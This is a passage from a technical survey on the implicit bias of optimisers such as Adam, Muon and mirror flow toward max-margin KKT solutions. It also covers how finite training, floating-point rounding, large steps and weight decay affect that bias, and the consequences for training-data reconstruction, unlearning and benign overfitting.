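| above 1/L − ½ | above −0.17 | KKT conditions of a weighted Euclidean problem that depends on the run |

A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it falls in the last row when L > 2. A rate of t^(−½) falls in the middle row for all L ≥ 2.

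The cause is that v, the running average of squared gradients, can decay only so fast. Each step multiplies an old gradient's contribution to v by β_2, so √v can shrink no faster than exp(−ct/2), where c = −log β_2.

1. If Adam moved every weight by the full learning rate, the weights would grow like t^(α + 1) and the signed outputs like t^(L(α + 1)). When α is above 1/L − 1, the gradient would then shrink faster than √v can, and the updates m/√v would become tiny. The two effects balance when the loss falls roughly like exp(−ct/2), whatever the schedule.
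2. The signed outputs then grow in proportion to t and the weights like t^(1/L), so the weights move at a speed of order t^(1/L − 1). Since the learning rate is t^α, the ratio |m|/√v must shrink like t^(−ζ), with ζ = α + 1 − 1/L.
3. Multiplying v by exp(ct) undoes the forgetting. The logarithm of the product grows at the rate c g²/v, where g is the current gradient, and this rate is of order t^(−2ζ). Its total growth is finite if 2ζ > 1, which is the condition α > 1/L − ½.

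Above the threshold, exp(ct)v therefore converges to a fixed number ω_j for each parameter j. Late gradients contribute almost nothing to ω_j, so it preserves a record of the early ones. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a permanently different learning rate for each parameter, proportional to 1/√ω_j. Gronich and Vardi prove that every limit point of the direction, after rescaling, is a KKT point of

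minimise ½(√ω_1 θ_1² + √ω_2 θ_2² + …) subject to q_n(θ) ≥ 1 for every n

where parameters with ω_j = 0 get an arbitrary weight of 1.

In a linear classifier, for example, the early gradients can change the solution, although with L = 1 the freezing requires a learning rate that grows faster than √t. If the example (20, 5), also labelled +1, is added to (1, 2), it is easy to fit and affects neither the Euclidean solution, along (1, 2), nor the max-norm solution, along (1, 1). But if it dominates the early gradients, √ω_1 may end up four times as large as √ω_2, and the solution of the weighted problem is then along (1, 8). If training starts from weights that already fit (20, 5) well, the gradients are nearly proportional to (1, 2) throughout, √ω_2 is twice √ω_1, and the weighted solution is along (1, 1).

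Gronich and Vardi use this dependence to prove an impossibility theorem. Suppose that, for every dataset and starting point, Adam's limiting direction is a KKT point of minimising some function R(θ) subject to the margin constraints. They prove that R must then be constant for deep linear networks with one neuron per layer, two-dimensional inputs and the exponential loss. For wider linear networks, they prove that R must be constant if it is convex, which rules out all squared norms. In the proof, the limit varies continuously with the starting point even with only two training points.

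In the experiments, three-layer ReLU networks were trained to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images, with ε = 0 and very small initial weights, until the loss reached 10⁻²⁰. The loss fell at the predicted exponential rate for every schedule with α of at least −0.5. At β_2 = 0.999, this rate is a tenfold drop about every 4,600 steps. The schedule with α = −0.7 gave the largest max-norm margin, while those with α = −0.1 and α = 0 gave small margins that were still falling. In a comparison of five constant-rate runs, a reference run had the largest margin under its own final weights ω, as the theory predicts.

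With standard initial weights, runs with ε = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 0 had similar margins for most of training. The Euclidean margin rose near the end of the ε = 10⁻⁸ runs, but the max-norm margins still differed between schedules, even though the eventual limit should be Euclidean. These experiments were small and full-batch, and no theorem yet covers a slowly decaying schedule with random batches.

### Muon and the spectral norm

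Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular components, each with a strength called a singular value. Idealised Muon averages the gradients and then sets all the non-zero singular values of the average to 1, so every component gets an equally large update. Without the averaging, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value.

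The matrix version of the point (1, 2) is a single training matrix, diag(2, 1), with label +1. On this example, gradient descent converges to the direction diag(2, 1), which maximises the margin in the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all the entries). Idealised Muon converges to the direction diag(1, 1), which maximises the margin in the spectral norm. Fan and co-authors proved in 2025 that idealised Muon maximises the spectral margin for linear classifiers with any number of classes.

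*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends this to KKT points for smooth homogeneous networks, under the same assumptions on the learning rate and direction as for Adam. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. Muon commonly trains only the matrices, and Adam trains the remaining parameters. The norm is then the larger of two numbers: the maximum norm of Adam's parameters, and the layers' largest spectral norm times the ratio of Adam's base learning rate to Muon's. Changing the ratio of the learning rates changes the margin problem.

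In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks learned to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). At a loss of 10⁻⁸, normalised gradient descent had the largest Euclidean margin, Signum and Adam the largest max-norm margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The same ordering held with ordinary ReLUs, although the theorem covers these only if the gradients of the outputs converge after rescaling, which they apparently did not do in these experiments.

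Computing singular values is too slow, so implementations of Muon divide the averaged gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then apply a fixed polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1 (Newton–Schulz iteration). Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version loses the spectral bias on linear classifiers and converges to the Frobenius solution.

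ε has a similar effect here to the one it has in Adam. Once the gradient G is much smaller than ε, the polynomial's input is close to G/ε. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, with a slope of 3.4445, so applying it five times multiplies the input by about 485. The update is then approximately a multiple of G, as in gradient descent. The errors in this approximation have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of the weights in a gradient descent run, which go to infinity.

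The change happens late, because at the default settings the gradient must fall well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before the polynomial is close to linear. For the logistic loss with inputs of norm 1, the proof also requires a constant step size below 10⁻⁹, though the condition for the exponential loss is much milder. The theorem therefore has little bearing on Muon at the losses where training normally stops.

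Removing ε does not restore the spectral solution. For the matrix diag(2, 1), five iterations with ε = 0 give an update whose first entry is 0.62 times the second, so the stronger component gets the smaller update. This ratio stays the same throughout training, and the limit maximises neither the Frobenius margin nor the spectral margin.

Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by using a cubic polynomial and increasing the number of iterations as training proceeds. With the exponential loss and a step size proportional to 1/(t + 1), the number of iterations must grow like log t, and their formula gives 69 iterations at step one million. On five synthetic datasets of 4 × 4 matrices, this version closely followed idealised Muon over 300,000 steps, while the version that used three iterations at every step favoured the Frobenius solution.

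There may also be several classifiers that maximise the spectral margin. For example, every diag(1, c) with c between −1 and 1 is optimal for the training matrix diag(1, 0). Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, therefore analyse the course of training to find which solution spectral descent reaches. In their data, each input combines a class signal with a random component that helps only to memorise its label, and some labels are wrong.

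In a simulation with 100 training examples and a 45% chance of a wrong label, Braun and colleagues changed only the arrangement of the random components. When these components shared a singular direction, spectral descent classified new examples almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the components pointed in many directions, gradient descent did substantially better. Neither margin gives better generalisation on all data. They also prove that a single spectral step can fit all the training labels and generalise well, but that further training can make the classifier considerably worse.

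### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes the geometry in another way. It applies the gradient to a transformed copy of the parameters:

d∇R(θ)/dt = −∇ℒ(θ)

where R is a strictly convex function called the potential. With R = ½‖θ‖², this is gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that for homogeneous networks with the exponential loss, once the loss is below 1, the direction converges to a KKT point of a max-margin problem. The objective depends on the shape of R far from the origin.

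Two potentials illustrate this on the training point (1, 2). If R is the sum of |w_j|³/3, the transformed parameters are w_j|w_j|. Starting from the origin, they grow in the ratio 1 to 2, so the weights point along (1, √2), the solution for the L3 norm. For the hyperbolic entropy, the transformed parameters are arcsinh(w_j/√λ), where λ > 0 is a constant. These also grow in the ratio 1 to 2, so when they equal a and 2a, the weights are √λ sinh(a) and √λ sinh(2a). The second weight is 2 cosh(a) times the first, and this factor goes to infinity as a grows, so the direction approaches (0, 1), the L1 solution.

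The constant λ does not affect this limit, but it strongly affects how fast training approaches it. At a training loss of 10⁻⁶, w_2 is 37 times as large as w_1 if λ = 0.0001, but only 3.8 times if λ = 1. For a network with n parameters, the paper's estimate of the time to get close to the limiting geometry grows like exp((√λ n)^L). Choosing λ = 1/n² avoids the exponential delay.

The L1 objective favours networks with few active neurons, while potentials with powers above 2 favour networks with many. In the paper's experiments with VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy of the potentials tested. More of the weights could also be removed from the network trained with it before accuracy dropped. With the tenth-power potential, a large λ left the weights distributed much as in gradient descent, although the theoretical limit is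 the same for large and small λ.

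## What survives in real training runs

The theorems so far assume that training runs forever in exact arithmetic, usually with very small steps, and that a homogeneous model can fit the data perfectly. Real training departs from each of these assumptions. Some departures only keep the weights from reaching the limit, while others change the problem that the limit solves.

### Finite training time

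A linear classifier approaches the SVM direction only at a rate of 1/log t. A network could do better where it matters, because its biases might move the decision boundary to the right place long before the weights settle. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* tests this on a very small network,

Φ = max{0, w_1 x + b_1} − max{0, w_2 x + b_2}

with two training points, x = 1 labelled +1 and x = −1 labelled −1. The margin here is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, so the best boundary is at 0. Gradient flow converges to that boundary once the average exponential loss is below ½.

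After each neuron has become active on only one of the two points, w_1 and b_1 grow by equal amounts, and b_2 grows as fast as w_2 falls. The boundary lies at

(b_2 − b_1) / (w_1 − w_2)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like log t. Unless the constant is zero, the boundary therefore approaches 0 only as fast as 1/log t. The paper proves this rate for gradient descent with a step size of at most 0.5, from almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5.

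The equations have an exact solution under gradient flow. When the weights start at w_1 = 3 and w_2 = −1 with zero biases, the boundary starts in the ideal place and then moves away from it.

| Time t | Position of the boundary | Angle between the weights and their limiting direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 51° |
| 50 | 0.14 | 29° |
| 10⁶ | 0.063 | 9° |
| 10¹² | 0.034 | 5° |

Training does not get within 0.01 of the best boundary until t is about 4 × 10⁴². In 10,000 simulated runs with standard random weights, about a quarter fitted both points, and in roughly a tenth of those the constant in the numerator was at least as large as in this example.

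The slow convergence that the paper calls prohibitive is a serious problem for arguments that need the limit itself, but a much smaller one for arguments that need only a decent margin. At t = one million, the margin in the table is 94% of its maximum. The paper also proves a finite-time bound for a range of starting weights, which shows that the boundary stays at least 1/(25 + 5 log(1 + 4ηt)) away from 0. When ηt is one million, this guarantees a shortfall of only 1%.

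Bao makes the related point that, in simulations of linear classifiers, the weight vector turns most of the way towards the SVM direction early in training and then mostly grows. The earlier dataset with 100 copies of one point behaves similarly, with its angle to that direction falling from 26° at the start to 14° at t = one million. Bao proves that, for small steps, the cosine of this angle initially rises by between two constant multiples of log log t. The proof explains only part of what the simulations show, because its guarantee ends when the cosine reaches about γ, the best margin, or √γ for favourable data. For γ = 0.1, those are angles of 84° and 72°. The lower multiple is also at most γ³/2, which is 0.0005 for the same γ.

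### Rounding in the softmax

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding 2⁻²⁴ or less to 1 leaves exactly 1. Standard software computes the probability of the correct class as 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other classes' scores. Once m passes 24 log 2 (about 16.6), the computed probability is exactly 1, so the loss on that example and its gradient with respect to the correct class's score are both zero.

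Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the threshold for three common formats.

| Format | Gap at which the probability rounds to 1 | Loss at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32 bits | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64 bits | 36.7 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The gradients for the wrong classes last longer than the gradient for the correct class. They vanish when the logit gap reaches about 88, where the wrong classes' exponentials become too small to represent. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of softmax collapse, absorption and underflow.

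Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) show in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that absorption can stop learning. They study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise much later. Their main task is addition modulo 113, and their networks include one with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on the full training set at each step without weight decay. With 40% of all pairs as training data, test accuracy never rose above chance. With more training data, it began to rise but stopped when a large share of the training examples had reached the rounding threshold. Computing the softmax in 64 bits delayed this, and using 16 bits made it happen sooner. Setting the correct-class gradients to zero by hand also stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is the best evidence that the rounding itself was responsible.

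They also found that, after a perfect fit, the updates pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine of up to 0.9 in the output layers. The theory of homogeneous networks predicts this alignment. It is harmless in exact arithmetic because the small part of each update perpendicular to the weights keeps improving the margin. In floating point, growth along the weights eventually pushes the outputs past the threshold, and the perpendicular part disappears too.

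Prieto and colleagues propose two remedies, and both change the margin problem. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential of each score z in the softmax with a function that grows linearly when z is positive and shrinks like 1/|z| when z is negative. Networks trained with it generalised without weight decay, but the resulting loss has a polynomial tail, and even for linear classifiers such losses can lead to a direction with a poor margin. The second, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. With very small steps the weight norm then stays constant, so training can at best find a stationary point of the loss on a sphere, which is close to a KKT direction only if the sphere is large.

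Barron and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rewrite the formula for its gradient. The exact gradient for the correct class is −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)), which a computer can evaluate accurately because the formula doesn't subtract two nearly equal numbers. On a modular arithmetic task without weight decay, a network with the standard formula reached 61% test accuracy by the time it hit the 32-bit threshold, then dropped to 23%. With the new formula, accuracy went on to reach 85%. The drop happened because Adam's running average of squared gradients decays while the gradients are zero. When a few examples then fall back below the threshold, Adam divides their gradients by a tiny number and takes a huge step.

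Rounding can sometimes improve the margin. Suppose a program trains a linear classifier on 100 copies of (0.5, 1.5) and one copy of (1.5, 0.5), and computes the gradient by subtracting the rounded 32-bit probability from 1. The probability for the 100 copies rounds to 1 first, which makes their gradient zero. Only the single point then contributes to the gradient, until its probability rounds to 1 as well. With very small steps and otherwise exact arithmetic, training stops at about t = 7 million, 8° from the SVM direction. Without rounding, the angle would be 13° at that time and would not fall to 8° until about t = 10¹². The direction where training stops is still not a KKT direction, and it depends on the order in which the examples' gradients become zero.

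### Large steps

The linear theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires a step size small enough for the loss to fall at every step. Practitioners often use larger steps, which make the loss oscillate as it falls over the long run, a regime called the edge of stability. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that the limiting direction is still the SVM solution for any constant step size. They assume that the support vectors span the same space as the whole dataset and have positive multipliers.

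For the two inputs (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), both labelled +1, the SVM direction is (1, 0), so the second weight should be small relative to the first. When gradient descent on the logistic loss starts at (0, 1) with a step size of 20, the loss rises from 1.6 to 7.4 and then to 10.1 in the first two steps. The second weight changes sign at each of the first eleven steps, while the first grows steadily because both examples push it in the same direction. By step 12 the weights are about (42, −4.3), the loss is 0.016, and the oscillation has ended.

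The logistic loss prevents divergence here because its slope never exceeds 1 in size, so an overshoot cannot be much larger than the step size. The slope of the exponential loss is unbounded. On the same data with a step size of only 4, the second weight goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 10,900, and the next loss is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Wu and colleagues prove that, on data of this kind, the exponential loss goes to infinity and the second weight changes sign at every step, so no limiting direction exists. Results for small steps usually treat the two losses as interchangeable, but this is wrong for large steps.

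*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when the support vectors do not span the data. Its datasets are symmetric about the SVM direction, so some components of the weights perpendicular to that direction depend only on examples with larger margins than the support vectors. If such an example's margin is *a* times the smallest, its influence at step *t* falls like *t*^(−*a*). Because *a* > 1, the sum of this influence over all steps is finite, and training can shrink these components only by a limited factor. If the early oscillation inflates one of them, part of the excess remains.

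In a three-dimensional experiment, Tarmoun and colleagues used step sizes from one to three times the stability threshold. Larger steps left a larger residual and a larger angle to the SVM direction, differences that were not visible in the loss. The angle still tends to zero as the weights grow, so step size does not change the limit. On other datasets, larger steps reduced the residual or had a mixed effect.

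For networks, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* extends its KKT theorem to gradient descent with any constant step size η, provided that the network is smooth enough and the loss has already fallen to a small enough multiple of 1/η. Because the theorem applies only from that point on, it cannot rule out that large early steps lead to a different KKT point from small ones. This possibility doesn't arise for a linear classifier, whose maximum-margin problem has only one KKT point.

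### Biases, skip connections and normalisation

Most modern networks are not homogeneous. Biases in later layers and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) break the scaling rule, and so do smooth activations such as GELU. The same paper replaces exact homogeneity with a condition on Euler's identity. A network is near-homogeneous of degree L if, for every training input and all parameters,

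|∇Φ(θ; x)·θ − L Φ(θ; x)| ≤ p′(‖θ‖)

where p is a polynomial of degree at most L with non-negative coefficients. The left side is zero for a homogeneous network. Here it may grow, but no faster than ‖θ‖^(L−1), while the outputs can grow like ‖θ‖^L. The definition also limits the outputs and their gradients to the growth rates of a homogeneous network.

Training must then reach a lower loss before the theorem applies. Instead of 1, the threshold for the exponential loss is exp(−p_a(‖θ‖)), where p_a is a polynomial of degree at most L − 1 that the paper constructs from p. From that point on, a corrected version of the smoothed margin keeps rising, the weights go to infinity and their direction converges. With a further smoothness assumption, the limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the homogenised network

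Φ_H(θ; x) = limit of Φ(rθ; x)/r^L as r → ∞

The homogenised network Φ_H is the part of the network that dominates when the weights are very large. Take the model Φ = wx + v max{0, wx}, in which the first term is a skip connection. Its degree is 2, and Φ_H = v max{0, wx}, so the skip connection does not appear in the limiting margin problem. However, its share of the output shrinks slowly during training. With the single example x = 1, labelled +1, and a start at w = 1 and v = 0, gradient flow keeps w equal to v + 1. The output is then w², of which the skip connection contributes w. Its share is still 27% at a loss of 10⁻⁶ and 19% at 10⁻¹². At realistic losses, the homogenised network may therefore describe the trained one poorly.

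Many standard components meet the near-homogeneity condition:

- fully connected and convolutional layers with biases, pooling layers and skip connections
- ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus, GELU, Swish and SwiGLU activations
- attention without a softmax, either linear or with a ReLU

VGG networks therefore qualify, as do ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalisation. Normalisation layers and softmax attention do not, because normalisation and the softmax function have bounded outputs, which corresponds to degree 0, and the definition starts at degree 1. This excludes the usual transformer, which has both.

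The KKT step assumes that the network has continuous gradients, which implies that Φ_H has them too. This excludes even GELU networks, whose gradients are continuous, because at very large weights they behave like ReLU networks, which have kinks. For GELU networks, the margin still rises and the weights still converge in direction, but the theorem does not show that the limit is a KKT point. Squared activations avoid this problem because a squared ReLU has a continuous gradient.

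### Data that no model can fit perfectly

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. If "the cat sat on the" appears three times in the training text, twice before "mat" and once before "sofa", no model can give both continuations a probability of 1, so the average loss on these three examples cannot fall below about 0.64, the entropy of a two-thirds to one-third split. The data are not separable, so none of the earlier theorems applies directly.

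Part of the problem still has no finite solution. Suppose the vocabulary has a third word, "roof", which never follows this context. To reach the minimum loss, the model must score "mat" exactly log 2 above "sofa", which is a finite gap. It must also give "roof" a probability of zero, which needs an infinite gap between the score of "roof" and those of the other two words.

Christos Thrampoulidis showed in 2024 that the weights split in the same way. His analysis covers a linear model in which each context has a fixed feature vector h, and the token scores are Wh for a trainable matrix W. It needs two conditions. Some W must reproduce the observed log-odds between all tokens that follow the same context. Some other W must give those tokens equal scores, above the scores of all tokens that never follow that context. Gradient descent then drives the loss to the entropy of the data. The component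 of W that controls differences between observed continuations converges to a finite value. The component perpendicular to it grows without limit, in the direction that solves

minimise ‖W‖² subject to equal scores for all tokens that follow the same context, and a score at least 1 lower for every token that does not

In the example with three words and a single feature equal to 1, the solution is (⅓, ⅓, −⅔). Training adds an ever larger multiple of this vector to a fixed vector in which the entry for "mat" exceeds the entry for "sofa" by log 2. The problem is convex, so its KKT point is again the global optimum. This point determines which tokens' probabilities go to zero, but not the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

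Both conditions hold if the feature vectors of all distinct contexts are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as contexts. Language models have thousands of features but vastly more contexts, and training also changes the features. But most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so contradictions are less common than the example suggests, and a large enough model could memorise most continuations. Pretraining usually ends well before a model does so. Barron and colleagues note that the extreme score gaps in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The theory of the limit is more relevant to classifiers trained for many passes over a small dataset.

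### Weight decay, label smoothing and early stopping

With a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², training can settle at finite weights. For the exponential loss, a stationary point satisfies

λθ = exp(−q_1) ∇q_1(θ) + … + exp(−q_N) ∇q_N(θ)

Dividing by λ gives the KKT stationarity condition exactly, with multipliers exp(−q_n)/λ. The only condition that fails is that examples whose signed outputs are above the minimum must have zero multipliers, because their multipliers are small but positive. The error shrinks slowly as λ decreases. For the dataset with 100 copies of one point, the minimiser is 17° from the SVM direction when λ = 10⁻⁴ and still 11° away when λ = 10⁻⁸.

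AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, behaves differently because it rescales the gradient. Its updates don't shrink until the gradient falls to about the stability constant ε, so weight decay can't balance them before then. Barron and colleagues predict that the score gap stops growing near log(1/ε). In a small transformer trained on modular addition with their corrected softmax, the gap stopped at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, close to the predicted 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The default ε of 10⁻⁸ therefore lets the gap grow just past the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. Without weight decay, the gap kept growing beyond log(1/ε).

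Label smoothing changes the targets so that growing the weights forever no longer lowers the loss. With ten classes and the common smoothing value of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The best score gap is then log 91, or about 4.5. If a model can reach this gap on every example, the loss is minimised at finite weights, where easy and hard examples have the same gap. Equalising the gaps is different from maximising the margin. For the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labelled +1, the SVM direction is (1, 0), which gives outputs in the ratio 1 to 2. Label smoothing requires equal outputs, so the weights converge to a multiple of (1, −1). That direction is 45° away and has a normalised margin of 0.71 instead of 1.

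Early stopping can end training before the KKT theorems apply. In Soudry and colleagues' image-classification run, stopping at the lowest listed validation loss would have left a network that still misclassified some training examples. Such a network has no positive margin on the training data, which the theorems require.

### The idealisations side by side

| Idealisation | What replaces it | Does the KKT statement survive? |
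|---|---|---|
| Infinite time | A finite run | Approximately; the direction can be many degrees from its limit |
| Exact arithmetic | 16-bit or 32-bit numbers | Until the score gaps reach the rounding threshold; a corrected softmax postpones this |
| Small steps | Large steps and an oscillating loss | Yes for linear classifiers with the logistic loss, under a condition on the support vectors; for networks, once the loss is low enough and under further conditions; it can fail for the exponential loss |
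| Homogeneity | Biases, skip connections, smooth activations | For the homogenised network, if its gradients are continuous; unproven with normalisation layers or softmax attention |
| Separable data | Contexts with several observed continuations | In linear models, for the part of the weights that grows without limit |
| No penalty | Weight decay | Approximately, at finite weights, for an ordinary squared-norm penalty |
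| Targets of 0 and 1 | Label smoothing | No |
| Training past a perfect fit | Early stopping | Not if training stops before every example is correct |

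## What a KKT point says about a trained classifier

Suppose that a homogeneous network has trained for long enough to satisfy the KKT conditions, at least approximately. Its weights are then a weighted sum of gradients,

θ = λ_1 ∇q_1(θ) + … + λ_N ∇q_N(θ)

in which only the support vectors have positive multipliers. Euler's theorem turns this into a formula for the output on any new input x:

Φ(θ; x) = (1/L) Σ λ_n y_n ∇Φ(θ; x)·∇Φ(θ; x_n)

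The prediction is a weighted sum of the support vectors' labels, and a label gets more weight when the network's gradient at that support vector is similar to its gradient at the new input. For example, the network with the inactive neuron ended at w_1 = (0, 2) and v_1 = 2. Its gradient at the input (0, 1) has an inner product of 2 with its gradient at each of the two training examples. Both multipliers are 2 and L = 2, so the formula gives 4, which matches the network's output.

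Some conclusions that researchers draw from these equations hold at every KKT point, even one with a poor margin. Conclusions that compare the trained network with the best possible one require training to have reached the global optimum.

### Recovering training examples from the weights

Someone who has the weights but not the data can search for inputs and non-negative multipliers that satisfy the first equation. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) showed that this can work. They trained three-layer networks on 500 images at a time, either animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 or odd and even digits from MNIST. Each of the CIFAR-10 network's about 4.1 million weights gives one equation, while 500 images and their multipliers make up only 1.5 million unknowns.

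The search recovered dozens of training images, with some noise. Good recoveries came only from examples on or near the margin, as the theory predicts, and larger training sets made recovery harder. The method also worked on a network with biases in every hidden layer, which the theorem for homogeneous networks does not cover. But Haim and colleagues picked out the best recoveries by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker could not do.

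A KKT point with a poor margin satisfies the same equation as the best one, so recovering training examples does not depend on global optimality. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to classifiers with several classes, and *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies it to models built on an already trained network. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the KKT conditions for the easier task of deciding which examples from a given pool were in the training set. According to its review of earlier work, full recovery had succeeded only with simple models and at most a few thousand training examples.

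The weights of a linear classifier do not determine its training data. For example, the SVM solution (½, ½) for the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) is also the solution for a single point at (1, 1), with a multiplier of ½. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks whose activation is a power of its input. With a linear activation, the KKT equations determine only the sum of λ_n y_n x_n, and with a squared activation only the matrix Σ λ_n y_n x_n x_nᵀ. With a cube or a higher power, they almost always determine every support vector, provided that the inputs are linearly independent and of length 1 and the network is wide enough. For a cubic activation, "wide enough" means at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons for inputs with d coordinates, which is 55 neurons for d = 10 and about 308,000 for MNIST images.

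Because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, they inherit some of the ambiguity of linear classifiers. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that two support vectors with the same label and the same active neurons can merge into one, and one can split into two, without violating the KKT conditions. If the training inputs do not span the whole input space, a two-layer network is also consistent with datasets arbitrarily far from the true one. For instance, the weights of the network with the inactive neuron satisfy the KKT conditions for the examples (c, ¼) and (−c, ¼) whatever the value of c, so nobody can tell from the weights that c was 1.

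In an experiment with 500 random points on a sphere, Refael and colleagues started the search at different distances from the origin. All runs fitted the equations about equally well but ended at very different distances from the true data. The objective was about 330 in every run, whereas it is zero for the alternative datasets in the theorem. The experiment therefore shows sensitivity to the starting point more than it tests the theorem. Shifting every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images by a secret constant also made recovery worse, and a large shift made it fail.

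Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training can make recovery less reliable, because points can split further when the KKT conditions hold more exactly. Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their results, but they used the known range of pixel values to guide the search, so the two findings are compatible. Most attackers would also know that range, so the ambiguity offers less protection in practice than readers might infer from the theorem.

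Recovery has been proved to succeed in restricted settings. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) treats inputs that are single numbers. For example, with one neuron and one training example, the output reaches the margin at only one input, which must be the training example. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, prove approximate recovery for wide networks with a random, fixed first layer. They use the squared loss. The change in the weights during training is also a sum of gradients for this loss, so this kind of leakage is not specific to cross-entropy or margins.

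### Removing the influence of one example

If the weights are a sum of contributions from the support vectors, subtracting λ_r ∇q_r(θ) should remove example r. One step of gradient ascent on that example's loss, with the right step size, performs this subtraction. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that the method works when the inputs have lengths close to 1 and are nearly orthogonal. For a network with m hidden neurons and fixed output weights, the inner product of any two inputs must be at most ε/(4Nm), where ε is at most 0.01. After the step, the weights have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 82ε/N with an approximate KKT point for the remaining examples.

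This is a very strong assumption. With 10 examples, 100 neurons and ε = 0.01, the inner products must stay below 0.0000025. Even a typical pair of random vectors would need about 160 billion dimensions to meet this bound. In an experiment by Melamed and colleagues with 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, step sizes far from the prescribed one gave a clearly worse fit to the KKT conditions.

Without near-orthogonality, the method can fail completely. For the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labelled +1, the SVM solution is (1, 0), and the second example has a multiplier of zero. Subtracting the first example's contribution leaves the zero vector, but an SVM trained on the second example alone gives (0.4, 0.2). Near-orthogonality prevents this by making every example a support vector.

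For linear classifiers, Melamed and colleagues also prove that the result is close to the SVM solution for the remaining data, which retraining would approach. For networks, they prove only that it is close to some approximate KKT point. They present this as a necessary condition for successful unlearning, since retraining also leads to such a point. It is not sufficient, because retraining might lead to a different KKT point.

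### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

A classifier that fits every training example also fits the mislabelled ones. Benign overfitting means that it does so and still classifies new examples about as well as possible. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, derive this from the KKT conditions for two-layer leaky ReLU networks with a trained first layer and nearly orthogonal inputs. They show that such a network has the same decision boundary as the linear classifier

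z = s_1 y_1 x_1 + … + s_N y_N x_N

in which all the coefficients are positive and of similar size. If the inputs have equal lengths and are almost exactly orthogonal, the largest coefficient is at most about 1/α² times the smallest, where α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs.

A numerical example with equal coefficients shows why the wrong labels do little harm. Each input is μ or −μ, depending on its true class, plus a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise in one million dimensions, with ‖μ‖² = 1,000. Ten of the 100 training labels are wrong. Correct labels therefore outnumber wrong ones by 80, and dividing z by 80 gives μ plus 1/80 of the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

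- On a mislabelled training example, μ contributes −1,000 to the signed output, but the example's own noise vector contributes about 1,000,000/80 = 12,500. The classifier therefore fits the wrong label.
- On a new example, μ contributes 1,000 and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 130. The classifier therefore predicts the true class almost every time.

The noise vector of each training example points in a direction that hardly affects the classifier's output on any other example, so the classifier can use that direction to fit the example's label.

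Frei and colleagues prove that networks tolerate a share of wrong labels of up to 0.49α², or about 12% for α = ½, compared with 49% for linear classifiers. In one of their settings, the inputs are d-dimensional Gaussians whose first coordinate has variance d^ρ, with ρ between ½ and 1, and whose other coordinates have variance 1. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if d is at least N^(1/(1−ρ)) for N training examples, the test error exceeds the share of wrong labels by at most d^((1−2ρ)/2). With ρ = ¾ and 100 examples, d must be at least 100 million, and at that size the excess error is at most about 1%.

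The proof uses only the KKT conditions. But under the same near-orthogonality assumption, the max-margin problem for these leaky ReLU networks has only one KKT point, so requiring the global optimum would not weaken the result.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

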